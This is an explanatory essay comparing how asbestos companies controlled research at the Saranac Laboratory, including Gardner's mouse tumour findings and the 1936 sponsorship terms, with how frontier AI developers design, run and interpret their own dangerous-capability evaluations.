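# Asbestos industry control of health research compared with AI developers' evaluation of their own dangerous capabilities

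## What is being compared?

From the late 1920s to the 1950s, Johns-Manville and other asbestos companies paid scientists to find out whether asbestos dust made people ill. Much of the animal research took place at a laboratory in Saranac Lake, New York. The companies owned the results and decided which to publish.

In 2026 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies mostly write the tests, run them and interpret the scores themselves, and they decide whether a model needs stronger protection before anyone uses it. Outside reviewers take part on terms agreed with the companies.

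Asbestos companies controlled much of the research into the health effects of asbestos, and AI developers control much of the testing of their own models for dangerous capabilities. In both cases, the organisation in charge stands to lose from a bad result. The cases also differ in many ways, and how useful the comparison is depends on those differences.

### Asbestos and its diseases

Asbestos is a group of six natural minerals that split into fine fibres. The fibres are strong and resist heat, and mills can spin and weave them into cloth. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017) quotes the writer Paul Brodeur as saying that about a million fibrils of chrysotile fit side by side in an inch, compared with 630 human hairs. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the most common commercial type and the type companies mined in Quebec. Manufacturers put asbestos into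 roofing, pipe covering, brake linings and cement, and shipyards used it to insulate warships during the Second World War. By the 1960s and 1970s, the United States consumed more than 700,000 tons a year.

People who breathe asbestos dust can develop lung cancer, asbestosis (permanent scarring of the lungs) or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Mesothelioma is almost always fatal, often within a year of the first symptoms. The World Health Organization's *Asbestos* (2024) attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to exposure at work and classes every form of asbestos, including chrysotile, as a cause of cancer. The Health and Safety Executive's *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026) puts deaths in Great Britain at around 5,000 a year. Mesothelioma accounted for 2,146 in 2024 and lung cancer for roughly as many, while 503 death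 certificates mentioned asbestosis without mesothelioma.

Mesothelioma is so strongly linked to asbestos that a handful of cases in one workforce is a warning. A lung cancer caused by asbestos usually looks like one caused by tobacco, and only a comparison between large groups of people shows the excess. The British statisticians cite a pooled analysis in which chrysotile, the type of asbestos that came from Quebec, accounted for more than 500 excess lung cancers and only 55 mesotheliomas. For crocidolite, or blue asbestos, the figures were 160 and 341. Chrysotile therefore mostly caused the cancer that is harder to trace to asbestos.

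The long delay between first exposure and disease, called latency, makes the connection even harder to see. For mesothelioma it is typically at least 30 years, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (2025). *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics* (2022) reports a mean of 33.7 years for mesothelioma and 40.1 for lung cancer among South Korean patients. *Latency Period Among Asbestosis Cases in South Korea* (2025) gives 45 to 46 years for asbestosis, though thick dust could cause that disease much sooner. In American textile mills of the 1930s, most workers with more than fifteen years in the trade already had changes visible on an X-ray.

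A man who started at an asbestos plant in 1930 might therefore feel well until the 1960s and then die of a cancer that nobody thought to connect with his first job. Anyone who waited for the death records to settle the matter would wait for a generation, while new workers went on breathing the dust. This is why early research was worth so much. A mouse or a guinea pig lives for only a few years, so a laboratory could watch the effects of lifelong exposure while the workers were still young. (Whether a mouse is a good stand-in for a miner is a separate question.)

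Early studies of workers could help too, provided they included people with long exposure. During the war, the US Navy and the US Maritime Commission surveyed pipe coverers in four shipyards. The investigators found three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was safe as long as the air held fewer than five million dust particles per cubic foot. But as Lemen and Landrigan point out, the great majority of the men had been exposed for less than five years, too short a time for slower cases to appear. Public bodies ran the survey, not asbestos makers, but they had their own pressing interest in getting ships built. Philip Drinker, a health consultant to the Maritime Commission, wrote that "we must condone practices that we would not accept in peacetime".

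### Johns-Manville and the Saranac Laboratory

Henry Ward Johns founded his business in New York in 1858, and in 1901 it merged with the Manville Covering Company of Milwaukee. By 1930 Johns-Manville was the largest asbestos company in the United States. It employed 10,000 people, ran 12 factories and made more than 1,000 products, using fibre from its own mines in Quebec and Arizona. A finding that asbestos caused cancer could therefore hurt it as a mine owner, employer and seller.

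Edward Livingston Trudeau, a doctor who had tuberculosis himself, founded the Saranac Laboratory in 1894 to study the disease, before the laboratory had any connection to asbestos. The American Society for Microbiology's *Saranac Laboratory Designated as Milestones in Microbiology Site* (2019) describes it as the first facility in the country built specifically for tuberculosis research. Part of its early work was to check other people's claims. Baldwin's *Saranac Lake and the Saranac Laboratory for the Study of Tuberculosis* (1932) recalls animal experiments on creosote, peppermint inhalations and a score of tuberculins and gland extracts, which enthusiasts and sellers usually promoted without proof that they were effective or harmless.

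Around 1920 the laboratory began studying industrial dust because tuberculosis was common in the dusty trades. Its researchers kept animals in dust-filled enclosures for long periods, then examined their lungs. These experiments produced silicosis, the lung disease caused by quartz dust, in animals for the first time. LeRoy Gardner, a pathologist, led much of this work. North Country at Work's *Two doctors examine a wall of lung samples inside the Trudeau Sanitarium* lists him as director from 1927 to 1946.

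The laboratory was short of money. Baldwin, who directed the foundation that helped to pay for it, said the dust research had supporters including the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company, the US Public Health Service and former patients, but he called their support inadequate and asked for another $300,000. He also mentioned that lawsuits for more than $3 million were pending against makers of quartz and asbestos products, and argued that lawmakers needed exact data on dusts to write sensible compensation laws. Few laboratories had the skills to do this research, so companies with a great deal at stake were natural customers. Gardner did his later asbestos experiments, including one in which mice developed lung tumours, for industrial sponsors. Schepers (1995), in *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries*, writes that Gardner did not have the sponsors' permission to publish.

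### Testing an AI model for danger

The AI models discussed here are computer programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Frontier models are among the most capable of their time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them. Developers don't program a model's abilities in one by one, so they have to test a new model to learn what it can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm.

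One common form of evaluation is the uplift trial. Testers recruit people with no special training and give them all the same difficult task, which is related to the real danger but safer. Half may use only the internet, while the rest may also use the model. If both groups do about equally badly, the model has added little, but if the group with the model does far better, the model may be able to make a novice dangerous.

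The developer compares the result with a capability threshold it set beforehand, which is a level of ability at which stronger safeguards or other action are due. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a version of the policy of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the lower one if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI commits not to release a model above that threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the higher one if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI's policy then requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

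A company publishes its thresholds and promises in a document called a safety framework. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks in December 2025. Nine of the twelve had set capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for automating AI research. Only seven addressed elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show the most it can do by using tools, prompting or further training. The omission matters because a poor score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out.

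Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and governments have since added some requirements. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though the thresholds in it are still the developer's own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Applying a threshold to a borderline model is more complicated than the wording suggests.

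### The seven stages of a safety test

Any safety test, whether of a dust, a drug or an AI model, involves seven tasks that different people can do.

| Stage | Animal experiment on a dust | Danger test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Which disease to look for | Which dangerous ability to look for |
| Designing the study | Species, amount of dust, length of exposure | Tasks, comparison group, pass mark |
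| Running it | Exposing the animals, examining the tissue | Putting the model through the tasks, with more or less elicitation |
| Interpreting it | Whether a growth is a cancer | Whether the scores cross the threshold |
| Owning the data | Slides, notes, reports to the sponsor | Transcripts, scores, the model itself |
| Publishing | A journal article, or nothing | A public report, complete or with passages removed |
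| Deciding what to do | Cut the dust, warn workers, stop selling | Release, add safeguards, hold back |

Controlling a single stage of a study can be enough to keep it from finding a harm. Suppose a company pays a hospital to test a new sleeping pill that, though nobody knows it yet, damages the liver after about six months of use. If the company chooses the question and asks only whether the pill upsets the stomach, the doctors may never test anyone's liver. If they do test livers but the company has limited the trial to eight weeks, they will truthfully report that they found no damage.

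After the trial has run for a year, six of the 200 people on the pill have abnormal liver tests, compared with two of the 200 on a dummy pill. If the pill were harmless, chance alone would still produce a split at least that uneven in more than a quarter of such trials. One honest analyst could call the result noise and another could ask for a bigger trial, so it matters a good deal who makes the final judgment. Whoever owns the data decides whether a doctor outside the company can recount the cases. If the company has run five trials and publishes only the four that came out well, readers will be misled about the pill, even though everything published may be true. Finally, the company decides whether to sell the pill, sell it with a warning or drop it.

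The same thing can happen without bad faith. Schepers, a former director of the Saranac Laboratory who wrote partly to defend its work, describes a study there of Kaylo, an insulation product that was about 15 per cent asbestos. The manufacturer, Owens-Illinois Glass Company, wanted to know whether the dust would harm its staff or customers. Gardner took his task to be giving an early warning, so the plan was to kill groups of animals every three months and look for the first reaction in the lungs. Very few animals were left by the time cancer was likely to appear. Schepers saw abnormal cell growth and suspected that it came before cancer, but he could not tell whether it would last. He explains that a test for cancer would have let the animals live out their full lives. The plan suited the search for early lung reactions, but a reader would be mistaken to treat the study as evidence about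 cancer.

A sponsor's control over several stages of research is not sinister in itself. The company that makes a product often knows it best, and it may be the only party willing to pay for the work. Without sponsors, Saranac would have learned much less about dust. But sponsors can conclude that paying for research entitles them to own the results. In a letter catalogued as the Keasbey & Mattison Company's *Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments* (1948), an asbestos manufacturer called one of the laboratory's reports "the property of those who advanced the funds".

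A reassuring result may be weaker evidence of safety when the party with the most to lose controlled most stages of the research. Suppose a product has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a study would give a reassuring result 95 times in 100 if the product were safe and 10 times in 100 if it were dangerous. A reassuring result would then lower the chance of danger to just under 10 per cent. But if a narrow question, a short trial or a habit of withholding unfavourable findings meant that the study would reassure 80 times in 100 even when the product was dangerous, the same result would lower the chance of danger only to about 46 per cent.

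The weight a reassuring result deserves depends heavily on how likely that result would have been if the product were dangerous. Published results don't include this probability, so an outsider has to estimate it from what is known about who chose the question, who could see the data and who could stop a paper. By the same reasoning, when a company that held all those powers reports that its own product is dangerous, the report is unusually credible.

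## Who controlled the early research on asbestosis?

Doctors knew about asbestosis before any asbestos company paid to study it. By 1930 they had published about a dozen case reports linking asbestos to disease, and that year a British study found scarred lungs in roughly a quarter of asbestos workers. The scarring was worse in people who had worked longer or in dustier places. The study recommended dust control, respirators, regular medical examinations and teaching workers about the risk. The Illinois Supreme Court reviewed this literature in *McClure v. Owens Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1999), a case about an asbestos plant in Bloomington, Illinois.

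American companies therefore could not have kept the disease itself secret. They had much more say over the American evidence, because they owned the factories and medical files and could decide who examined the workers. They also had some idea of what an examination might find. Johns-Manville stated under oath in a Florida lawsuit in 1976 that it had recognised since about 1930 that too much asbestos dust over a long period might harm some miners and factory workers.

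### Metropolitan Life and the first studies

Johns-Manville first funded research through an insurer. According to the same sworn answers, the company contributed to a 1928 study at the Saranac Laboratory that the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company sponsored. *Asbestos: $cience for $ale* (Kotelchuck 1975), a fierce attack on the industry, puts the start in 1929. Gardner published the results in the *Journal of Industrial Hygiene* in March 1931, so at this stage industry money did not stop him from publishing.

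Metropolitan Life had conflicting financial interests. A life insurer loses money when its customers die young, and Kotelchuck reports that American and Canadian insurers had stopped selling personal policies to asbestos workers by 1918. But Metropolitan also sold group insurance to manufacturers, and some of its largest customers had dust problems of their own.

Anthony Lanza, Metropolitan's assistant medical director, described the insurer's position in an internal memo, *Summary Report on Status of the Dust Question in Industry* (1935). Workers were suing their employers over silica dust for a total he put at well over $100 million, and people exposed to other dusts had begun to sue as well. Metropolitan had given Saranac $5,000 a year for several years and also shared the cost of dust research with the US Public Health Service. Lanza's office had persuaded two associations of casualty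 insurers to give Saranac $5,000 a year each. In January 1935, about 200 industry representatives had met in Pittsburgh to discuss joint action on dust, including medical research and new laws. The listed participants included Vandiver Brown, Johns-Manville's chief attorney, and a man from Saranac.

Lanza saw no conflict in this. He wrote that Metropolitan stayed out of lawsuits and legislation, and that people in industry felt it had "no ax to grind". He may well have believed it, but Metropolitan was now helping to fund the main laboratory, working alongside the government's health service and advising the manufacturers, so a disagreement among those three was less likely to become public.

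### The survey of 126 workers

Johns-Manville and other asbestos companies also asked Metropolitan to study the workers themselves. Johns-Manville said that the industrial hygiene division of McGill University in Montreal did the work. In 1930, F. G. Pedley, a doctor in the division, sent Lanza a report on men in the Quebec mining towns of Asbestos and Thetford Mines. The full study appeared in the first 1935 issue of the government's *Public Health Reports*, more than four years after Lanza received some of the findings.

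According to Kotelchuck, the doctors examined 126 people chosen at random from five mines and plants in the United States and Canada, most of which Johns-Manville owned. They classed 67 as having asbestosis and 39 as doubtful, and found no sign of it in the other 20.

In the sample, 53 per cent of workers had asbestosis. A random sample of this size could be off by about nine percentage points either way, so even a cautious estimate is that more than two in five workers had the disease. The British study had found it about half as often, though its doctors may have used different criteria for diagnosis.

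Before publication, Lanza let attorneys for Johns-Manville and Raybestos-Manhattan, another asbestos manufacturer, review the text. Their letters about it date from December 1934, weeks before it appeared. Lanza adopted the changes they suggested. According to evidence the Illinois Supreme Court summarised, these changes either favoured the industry or fitted its legal positions. Barry Castleman, a historian of asbestos research who testified for the plaintiffs, said the changes were inconsistent with the medical and government literature of the day.

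According to a podcast by the law firm Danziger & De Llano, one deleted sentence was "It is possible for uncomplicated asbestosis to result fatally", which would have mattered a great deal to readers. The firm earns its money by suing asbestos companies, so its account alone would not settle the matter, but the court's summary suggests that cuts of this kind were made.

The Public Health Service printed the number of workers in each group, but Kotelchuck complains that it gave no percentages and moved on without comment. It also dismissed the coughing and breathlessness that workers described, which are typical early signs of asbestosis, remarking that "Too much emphasis should not be placed on statements of subjective symptoms". Kotelchuck adds that most of the workers had not been exposed long enough to reach the severe stage of the disease, so the study was unlikely to find it.

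Kotelchuck goes too far when he calls the government a "handmaiden to industry" here. Anyone who read the report could see that only 20 of the 126 were clear and could work out the percentages. A doctor might also have had honest reasons for distrusting symptoms that he could not measure. The lawyers influenced how serious the disease seemed much more than how common it seemed. Readers had no way to know that a company's attorney had gone over the paragraph on whether asbestosis killed people.

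### Keeping asbestosis out of the trade press

In September 1935 the editor of *Asbestos*, the industry's monthly magazine, asked Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, whether he would object to an article about asbestosis and the efforts to control it. "Always you have requested that for certain obvious reasons we publish nothing", she wrote, adding that the magazine had naturally respected his wishes. A 1978 news report, reposted by Common Dreams (2024), quotes her letter.

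Simpson passed the question to Brown five days later. He remarked that the magazine had been "very decent" about not reprinting British articles on asbestosis, and added his own view that "the less said about asbestos the better off". Brown agreed that it would be better to print nothing about the disease.

This exchange is probably the most famous in the history of asbestos, but its importance is easily overstated. Simpson and Brown had no power over the medical journals, which went on publishing cases, and the government had printed Lanza's figures nine months earlier. The two men could, however, keep the subject from readers of a trade magazine, such as managers of small factories, who were unlikely to follow the medical literature and could have bought fans and respirators. The proposed article was partly about how to control the disease, so keeping the article out also withheld advice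 on prevention.

The letters also show how the two companies worked together. Simpson consulted a competitor's lawyer before answering the editor, and a year later the same lawyer was organising a research programme on behalf of both companies and several others.

### The Saranac agreement of November 1936

Brown and Gardner had already discussed using the laboratory's dusting chambers for new animal experiments with asbestos, and lacked only the money. On 20 November 1936 Brown wrote to Gardner that he had found it. The Illinois Appellate Court quotes his letter and Gardner's answer at length in *Rodarmel v. Pneumo Abex, L.L.C.* (2011), in which a woman with mesothelioma sued two companies, one of them the successor to a sponsor.

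Nine companies signed a memorandum promising to pay:

- American Brakeblok, a division of the American Brake Shoe Company
- Asbestos Manufacturing Company
- Gatke Corporation
- Johns-Manville
- Keasbey & Mattison
- Raybestos-Manhattan
- Russell Manufacturing Company
- UNARCO (Union Asbestos and Rubber Company)
- United States Gypsum Company

The nine companies were to pay $5,000 a year for about three years, or about $556 a year each if split evenly. The work took longer than planned, and by 1943 they had spent about $30,000 over seven years. This was a trivial amount for companies of their size, and it gave them a say over the most experienced dust laboratory in the country.

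Brown then set out what he expected the experiments to answer:

1. How much dust does it take to cause asbestosis?
2. Does the dust cause asbestosis in lungs that have had no earlier infection, and can animals without infection develop the X-ray changes of advanced human cases?
3. Does the scarring get worse after exposure to the dust has stopped?
4. Does the harm come from the silicon in asbestos or from its fibrous structure?
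5. Do "asbestos bodies", which are inhaled fibres that have acquired a coating in the lung, help a doctor to diagnose the disease?

These are reasonable scientific questions, and a laboratory with no sponsor might have asked most of them. But the answer to each could also affect how much the companies had to pay. If they knew a safe level of dust, they would know how much ventilation to buy. If the disease required an earlier infection, a company could blame the infection. Claims would be smaller if the scarring stopped when exposure stopped than if it continued for life. The court noted evidence that Brown hoped for data favourable to the industry that would stand up in court, and that Johns-Manville wanted to avoid paying compensation for asbestos diseases.

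None of the five questions was about cancer. Two doctors in South Carolina had reported a possible link between asbestos and lung cancer only the year before, so the omission may have been innocent. It mattered later, when some of Gardner's mice developed tumours that the experiment was not designed to study.

Brown wrote that the results would be "the property of those who are advancing the required funds", and that the sponsors would decide "whether, to what extent and in what manner" to make them public. If the sponsors did want to publish, Gardner would also have to submit his manuscript for their approval first. Neither condition had a time limit after which the laboratory could publish anyway, or an exception for a finding that workers were in danger.

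Gardner wrote back three days later and accepted both conditions. The laboratory was short of money, so he had little bargaining power, but there is no sign that he regarded the terms as unusual. When Owens-Illinois hired Saranac to test its Kaylo insulation in 1943, the laboratory said it would like to publish, but promised in the same correspondence to publish nothing without the company's permission.

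The Kaylo research shows what terms like these could mean in practice. The early reports were reassuring, but in November 1948 the laboratory told Owens-Illinois that Kaylo could cause asbestosis and "should be handled as a hazardous industrial dust". Its final report, in February 1952, advised taking every precaution against breathing the dust. That same year the company issued a brochure describing Kaylo as non-toxic, though witnesses at the trial disagreed about whether the word "toxic" covered a dust like asbestos. Saranac eventually published the research, but the article did not mention Kaylo or Owens-Illinois, so a builder who sawed Kaylo every day could not have learned from it that the dust was dangerous.

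The sponsors of the 1936 experiments were equally well informed. Schepers writes that Gardner sent his industrial sponsors quarterly reports from 1932 to 1946, including descriptions of lung changes that textbooks had not yet named. Other scientists had his 1931 article but waited another twenty years for an account of the later asbestos experiments.

The sponsors did not need to influence Gardner's experiments if they could wait for the results and then choose which to publish. Brown's terms did not require particular findings or forbid any line of investigation, and the companies might have approved every word Gardner wrote. A right to review a manuscript can also serve ordinary purposes, such as catching mistakes or protecting a trade secret.

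### What Johns-Manville told its workers

Johns-Manville routinely collected the best evidence on asbestosis, which was chest X-rays of people who worked with asbestos. It required its employees to have regular medical examinations that included a chest X-ray. Company doctors read the X-rays, and the company treated them as its property. A Johns-Manville employee testified in the *McClure* case that the company gave its workers no warnings about asbestos between 1946 and 1961. If a worker's X-ray showed asbestosis or another lung disease, the company kept this from him until the disease disabled him. This policy lasted until the early 1970s.

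In 1949, after surveying Johns-Manville's workers, Kenneth Smith, who ran the company's clinic in eastern Quebec, advised against telling a man about early changes on his X-ray as long as he could still work. One reason Smith gave was that "the company can benefit by his many years of experience" (quoted in Danziger & De Llano's *The Paper Trail*). The source is again a plaintiffs' law firm, but the advice agrees with the policy that the company's own employee described in court.

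The same podcast recounts a harsher explanation. Charles Roemer, who had worked for UNARCO, testified in 1984 that at a meeting in the early 1940s he asked Brown whether Johns-Manville would really let sick men work until they died. He recalled Brown replying, "Yes. We save a lot of money that way." This was one man's memory after some forty years, so it deserves less weight than a document from the time.

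A man who knew he had early asbestosis could try to get away from the dust, which weakened any argument for sparing him the diagnosis as bad news he could do nothing about. In September 1948 Saranac sent Johns-Manville a report on Gardner's experiments, which the company had helped to pay for. The report concluded that in animals the damage was limited once exposure ended, which suggested that leaving might do a sick worker some good. This gave at least a provisional answer to the third of Brown's five questions and a reason to tell workers they were sick, though Smith may never have seen the report.

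Kotelchuck describes how the policy affected Joseph Kiewleski, a machinist at Johns-Manville. After giving him a medical examination, the company made him a janitor without explaining why. Years later his own doctor told him that he had asbestosis, and that the company had moved him to get him away from the dust. In this case the company acted on what it knew and may have protected his lungs, but by not telling him, it left him unable to seek treatment, claim compensation or decide for himself whether to stay.

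The secrecy also held back research. To find out how often asbestos workers fell ill, a scientist needed to follow a whole workforce for years, and the companies had the personnel records. In April 1946 Gardner asked Johns-Manville to let him review all of its employees' X-ray films and publish what he found. He wrote that somebody ought to do this for the American industry, and that this person "should be outside of the industry" because the findings would then carry more weight. The court found no reply in the evidence before it, and Gardner died that October.

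### How much the sponsors controlled

The companies never controlled everything that doctors wrote about asbestos. Kotelchuck counted 63 papers on the subject published in the United States, Canada and Britain by 1960, of which the industry had sponsored only 11. The other 52 all treated asbestos as a cause of asbestosis and lung cancer, while the 11 denied the link with cancer and played down asbestosis. He concludes that the result depended on who was paying. The contrast is striking, though he sorted the papers himself and had already made up his mind about the industry. Most of the 52 were reports of a few patients or reviews of such reports, so a sceptic could say that the patients were exceptional. The large studies of American workers needed access that only an employer could give.

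Much of the evidence for what happened in private comes from lawsuits. Plaintiffs in the *Rodarmel* case used Brown's letter, Gardner's reply and the nine companies' memorandum as exhibits, and the Simpson letters also became court evidence. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law*, which partly blames Metropolitan Life for the decades it took the public to learn of the danger, relies heavily on company papers and testimony from litigation.

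Lawyers pick documents that help them win, so routine letters about dust filters would not have become exhibits. The surviving correspondence therefore can't be treated as a fair sample of what asbestos executives wrote. The defendants also searched the files, and one of them put Gardner's request for the X-rays into evidence.

This kind of selection distorts the meaning of some documents more than others. Simpson's remark about saying less might have reflected a passing mood, and more of his letters could change how we interpret it. The 1936 agreement is less affected because it governed the whole research programme, whatever else the two sides wrote to each other. The survey figures do not depend on the lawsuits at all, because they had been in a public journal since 1935. Kotelchuck used them three years before the Simpson letters made the news.

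By the end of 1936, the sponsors fully controlled three of the seven stages of a safety test at Saranac: they owned the data, decided on publication, and chose what to do about the results. They shared the choice of question with Gardner, who had discussed the experiments with Brown and may have suggested some of the five topics. Gardner designed the experiments, ran them and interpreted the tissue, but a sponsor who disliked his interpretation could refuse to approve the manuscript. Johns-Manville controlled all seven stages for the X-rays of its own workers.

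## What did the Saranac mouse experiments show?

Gardner was studying scarring when he noticed tumours in his mice, and he reported them to Johns-Manville in February 1943. Of 11 mice that had breathed chrysotile for at least a year, nine had tumours. Some later writers have taken this as early proof that asbestos causes cancer, but at least one has argued that the tumours were harmless and would have appeared anyway.

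### The 11 mice

Gardner kept his animals in an eight-foot cubical room, where a rotating paddle threw asbestos dust into the air. He ran four large experiments with different grades of asbestos, mostly on guinea pigs. The fourth used asbestos factory dust rich in long chrysotile fibres. This dust scarred the guinea pigs' lungs in about half the time finely ground asbestos took, even though there was less dust in the air. The result suggested that long fibres caused most of the damage.

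The mice were a minor part of the Saranac experiments. Twenty white mice breathed long-fibre asbestos dust, and 11 of them lived in it for a year or more without serious lung infection. These are apparently the 11 mice listed in Gardner's notes with numbers ranging from 2 to 19. *The Saranac Coverup*, an episode that Danziger & De Llano made for the History of Asbestos Podcast, mentions more than 800 mice, but that total includes mice that breathed silica, quartz or flint.

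It is unclear how much dust the mice breathed. Yearly averages of air samples from the cages ranged from 32 million to 43 million particles per cubic foot. Schepers gives a level of about five million for guinea pigs that breathed long-fibre chrysotile in the same period. The animals may therefore have breathed either roughly the level that the wartime shipyard investigators called safe or six to nine times as much.

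Many laboratory mice develop adenomas without exposure to dust. An adenoma is a benign growth of gland-like tissue. Unlike a cancer, it does not invade the tissue around it or spread to other organs. The table summarises Gardner's handwritten notes, which Schepers printed in 1995. The months are apparently the time each mouse spent in the dust.

| Mouse | Months | What Gardner noted | Type of finding |
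|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | Mass in the right lung, no spread; possibly the result of an abscess | Queried |
| 3 | 12 | "Fibrosarcoma?" growing from the middle of the chest into the lungs | Queried cancer |
| 4 | 18 | One small adenoma, and extra cell growth in a small airway | Small adenoma |
| 5 | 19 | Large tumour replacing a lobe of the left lung, with deposits in the liver and spleen | Cancer that had spread |
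| 6 | 20 | Small adenoma in the right lung; no description under the microscope | Small adenoma |
| 7 | 24 | Scattered nodules, some rather large, in the lung and airways | Adenoma-like nodules |
| 8 | 24 | Extra cell growth in the walls of small airways | No tumour |
| 15 | 18 | Small adenoma in the lower lobe | Small adenoma |
| 17 | 19 | Nothing described | No tumour |
| 18 | 20 | Lung tumour, and many masses in the abdomen, one blocking the bowel | Probable cancer |
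| 19 | 24 | Well-defined mass 6 mm across; "Adenoleiomyoma?" (a benign type) | Queried |

Mouse 5 is the clearest case of cancer, because its tumour had spread to the liver and spleen, which an adenoma does not do. Mouse 18 probably had cancer too, though the notes do not establish whether it began in the lung or the abdomen. (The typescript gives the lung tumour as two by three centimetres, which would hardly fit in a mouse's chest, so Gardner presumably meant millimetres.) Gardner could not decide whether mouse 2 had a true tumour, but thought the mass "different at least from the ordinary mouse adenoma".

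The notes show two likely cancers, or three if Gardner was right to suspect a sarcoma in mouse 3. The 81.8 per cent figure is therefore the rate for tumours of every kind, including three small adenomas. The rate for the two likely cancers alone is 18 per cent. Schepers, however, concludes that most of the tumours were malignant, and the History of Asbestos Podcast says that eight mice had malignant lung tumours.

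None of the mice had asbestosis. One theory at the time was that asbestos caused cancer only by scarring the lung first. Tumours in unscarred lungs suggested that the dust might cause cancer directly. If so, a dust limit low enough to prevent asbestosis might not prevent cancer.

### The missing comparison group

Nine of the 11 mice had tumours. Because the sample was so small, the true tumour rate among mice treated this way could plausibly have been anywhere from about 48 to 98 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). Even 48 per cent is well above the rate Gardner was used to.

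The sources disagree about that usual rate. Schepers writes that 81.8 per cent was six times the rate in the same kind of mouse in Saranac experiments without chrysotile, which implies a background of about 14 per cent. The History of Asbestos Podcast gives about 19 per cent for mice that breathed other dusts for as long, but also says that the asbestos mice had sixteen times the average rate. Those two figures are inconsistent, since 81.8 is only about four times 19, and a rate sixteen times lower would be about 5 per cent. "Sixteen" may be an error for "six".

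Luck alone does not plausibly explain the tumours, whether each mouse had a 5, 14 or 19 per cent chance of developing one anyway. Even at 19 per cent, nine or more of the 11 mice would develop tumours in only about one in 80,000 experiments.

The larger doubt is whether any of these rates applied to Gardner's 11 mice. He had no concurrent control group of mice from the same batch, kept at the same time and in the same conditions but breathing clean air. The mice from other experiments may have died younger, come from different breeding stock, or had their lungs searched less carefully for small adenomas. Gardner's mice also came from a strain prone to tumours. If 70 per cent of them would have had some kind of tumour by that age without asbestos, tumours would appear in nine or more of 11 mice in nearly a third of experiments.

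Gardner would have learned much more from a few dozen unexposed mice of the same stock than from a larger number of exposed mice. If he had found 900 tumours in 1,100 exposed mice, the interval around the tumour rate would have been only about five percentage points wide, but he still would not have known how many tumours to expect without asbestos.

### Gardner's caution

Gardner knew that the experiment was weak. The History of Asbestos Podcast quotes a letter he sent to Brown with the February 1943 report, in which he wrote that the cancer question now seemed more important than he had imagined and that he hoped to get money from cancer researchers to repeat the work. Because repeating it would take two or three years, he advised Brown that cancer "would better be omitted from the present report".

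The podcast is a weak source for such an important letter. A plaintiffs' law firm produced it, and according to the credits, the episode's author wrote it with Claude, an AI model. The episode gives the letter an exhibit number but does not reproduce it. But the letter helps the companies' case, so the firm had little reason to invent it. The letter also fits Schepers's account that Gardner next sought money for a better experiment.

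Gardner meant to leave cancer out only temporarily. He later wrote a monograph on asbestos, dated 1946, and Schepers indicates that it included the mouse tumours.

Gardner applied to the US National Cancer Institute for funding in March 1943. According to the podcast, he asked for $10,000 to study 500 mice bred to resist cancer. Schepers confirms that Gardner wanted resistant mice and a control group living at the same time. In January 1944 a committee unanimously turned him down, reportedly because the 81.8 per cent figure was meaningless without genetic controls. That was a fair criticism of the first experiment, but it was a poor reason to refuse the new one because the new one would have supplied the controls.

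The podcast also claims that Gardner could not ask his sponsors for the money because they would realise what he was looking for. But Brown had already been told what that was in the letter the podcast quotes. The $10,000 equalled only two years of the payments that the nine companies had agreed to in 1936, or about $1,100 per company. Schepers writes that the 1943 report frightened the companies and that they refused any further involvement.

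### The second mouse study, 1951–54

Gardner designed a controlled experiment in 1946 but died before he could run it. Arthur Vorwald, who took over the laboratory in 1947, did not want to run it. When Schepers visited in 1949, Vorwald told him that such research was unnecessary because dust diseases did not cause cancer. Vorwald's evidence was a 1938 paper he had co-written, which covered silica dusts but not asbestos.

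Vorwald changed his mind after Anthony Lanza asked him to carry out Gardner's plan. Lanza, who had let company lawyers edit the 1935 survey of asbestos workers, was now vice president of the board of the foundation that ran the laboratory. The Quebec Asbestos Mining Association, which represented the mining companies, paid for the work.

In 1951, a group of 179 mice from a cancer-resistant strain began breathing chrysotile every day at about five million particles per cubic foot, the recommended limit for workers. Another 181 mice breathed no chrysotile. Unlike the first study, this one used a suitable strain and a control group. It also exposed about 16 times as many mice.

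After 14 months, 9.5 per cent of the exposed mice (about 17) had lung tumours, compared with 5.5 per cent of the controls (about 10), a risk ratio of 1.73. Because so few mice had tumours, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio is wide, from roughly 0.8 to 3.7, which means chrysotile might have lowered the risk slightly, had no effect or more than tripled it.

Vorwald's contract ran out at this point, on 30 June 1952. Lanza recommended that he stay for another year so that the mice could complete 24 months of exposure. If the study had ended with the contract, the sponsor could have truthfully reported no statistically significant increase in tumours.

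By the time Schepers became director in 1954, all the mice had died. The laboratory's statistician, Stanley Kaszer, gave him a final risk ratio of 5.7, more than three times the interim figure. Schepers does not say how many mice had tumours by then, but the interim figures set a minimum. About 10 control mice already had tumours at 14 months. If the ratio counts every mouse that ever had a tumour, that number could not fall, so at least 56 exposed mice must have had one. Even with these minimum numbers, the confidence interval would be about 3 to 11, far above 1.

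This is much better evidence than the 11 mice, but it has gaps. Schepers could not find out which tumours were malignant, because Vorwald had taken the slides and records to Wayne State University. Nobody published the study, so the final ratio comes from Schepers's account four decades later. If the exposed mice lived longer than the controls, they had more time to develop tumours, which a simple ratio would not account for.

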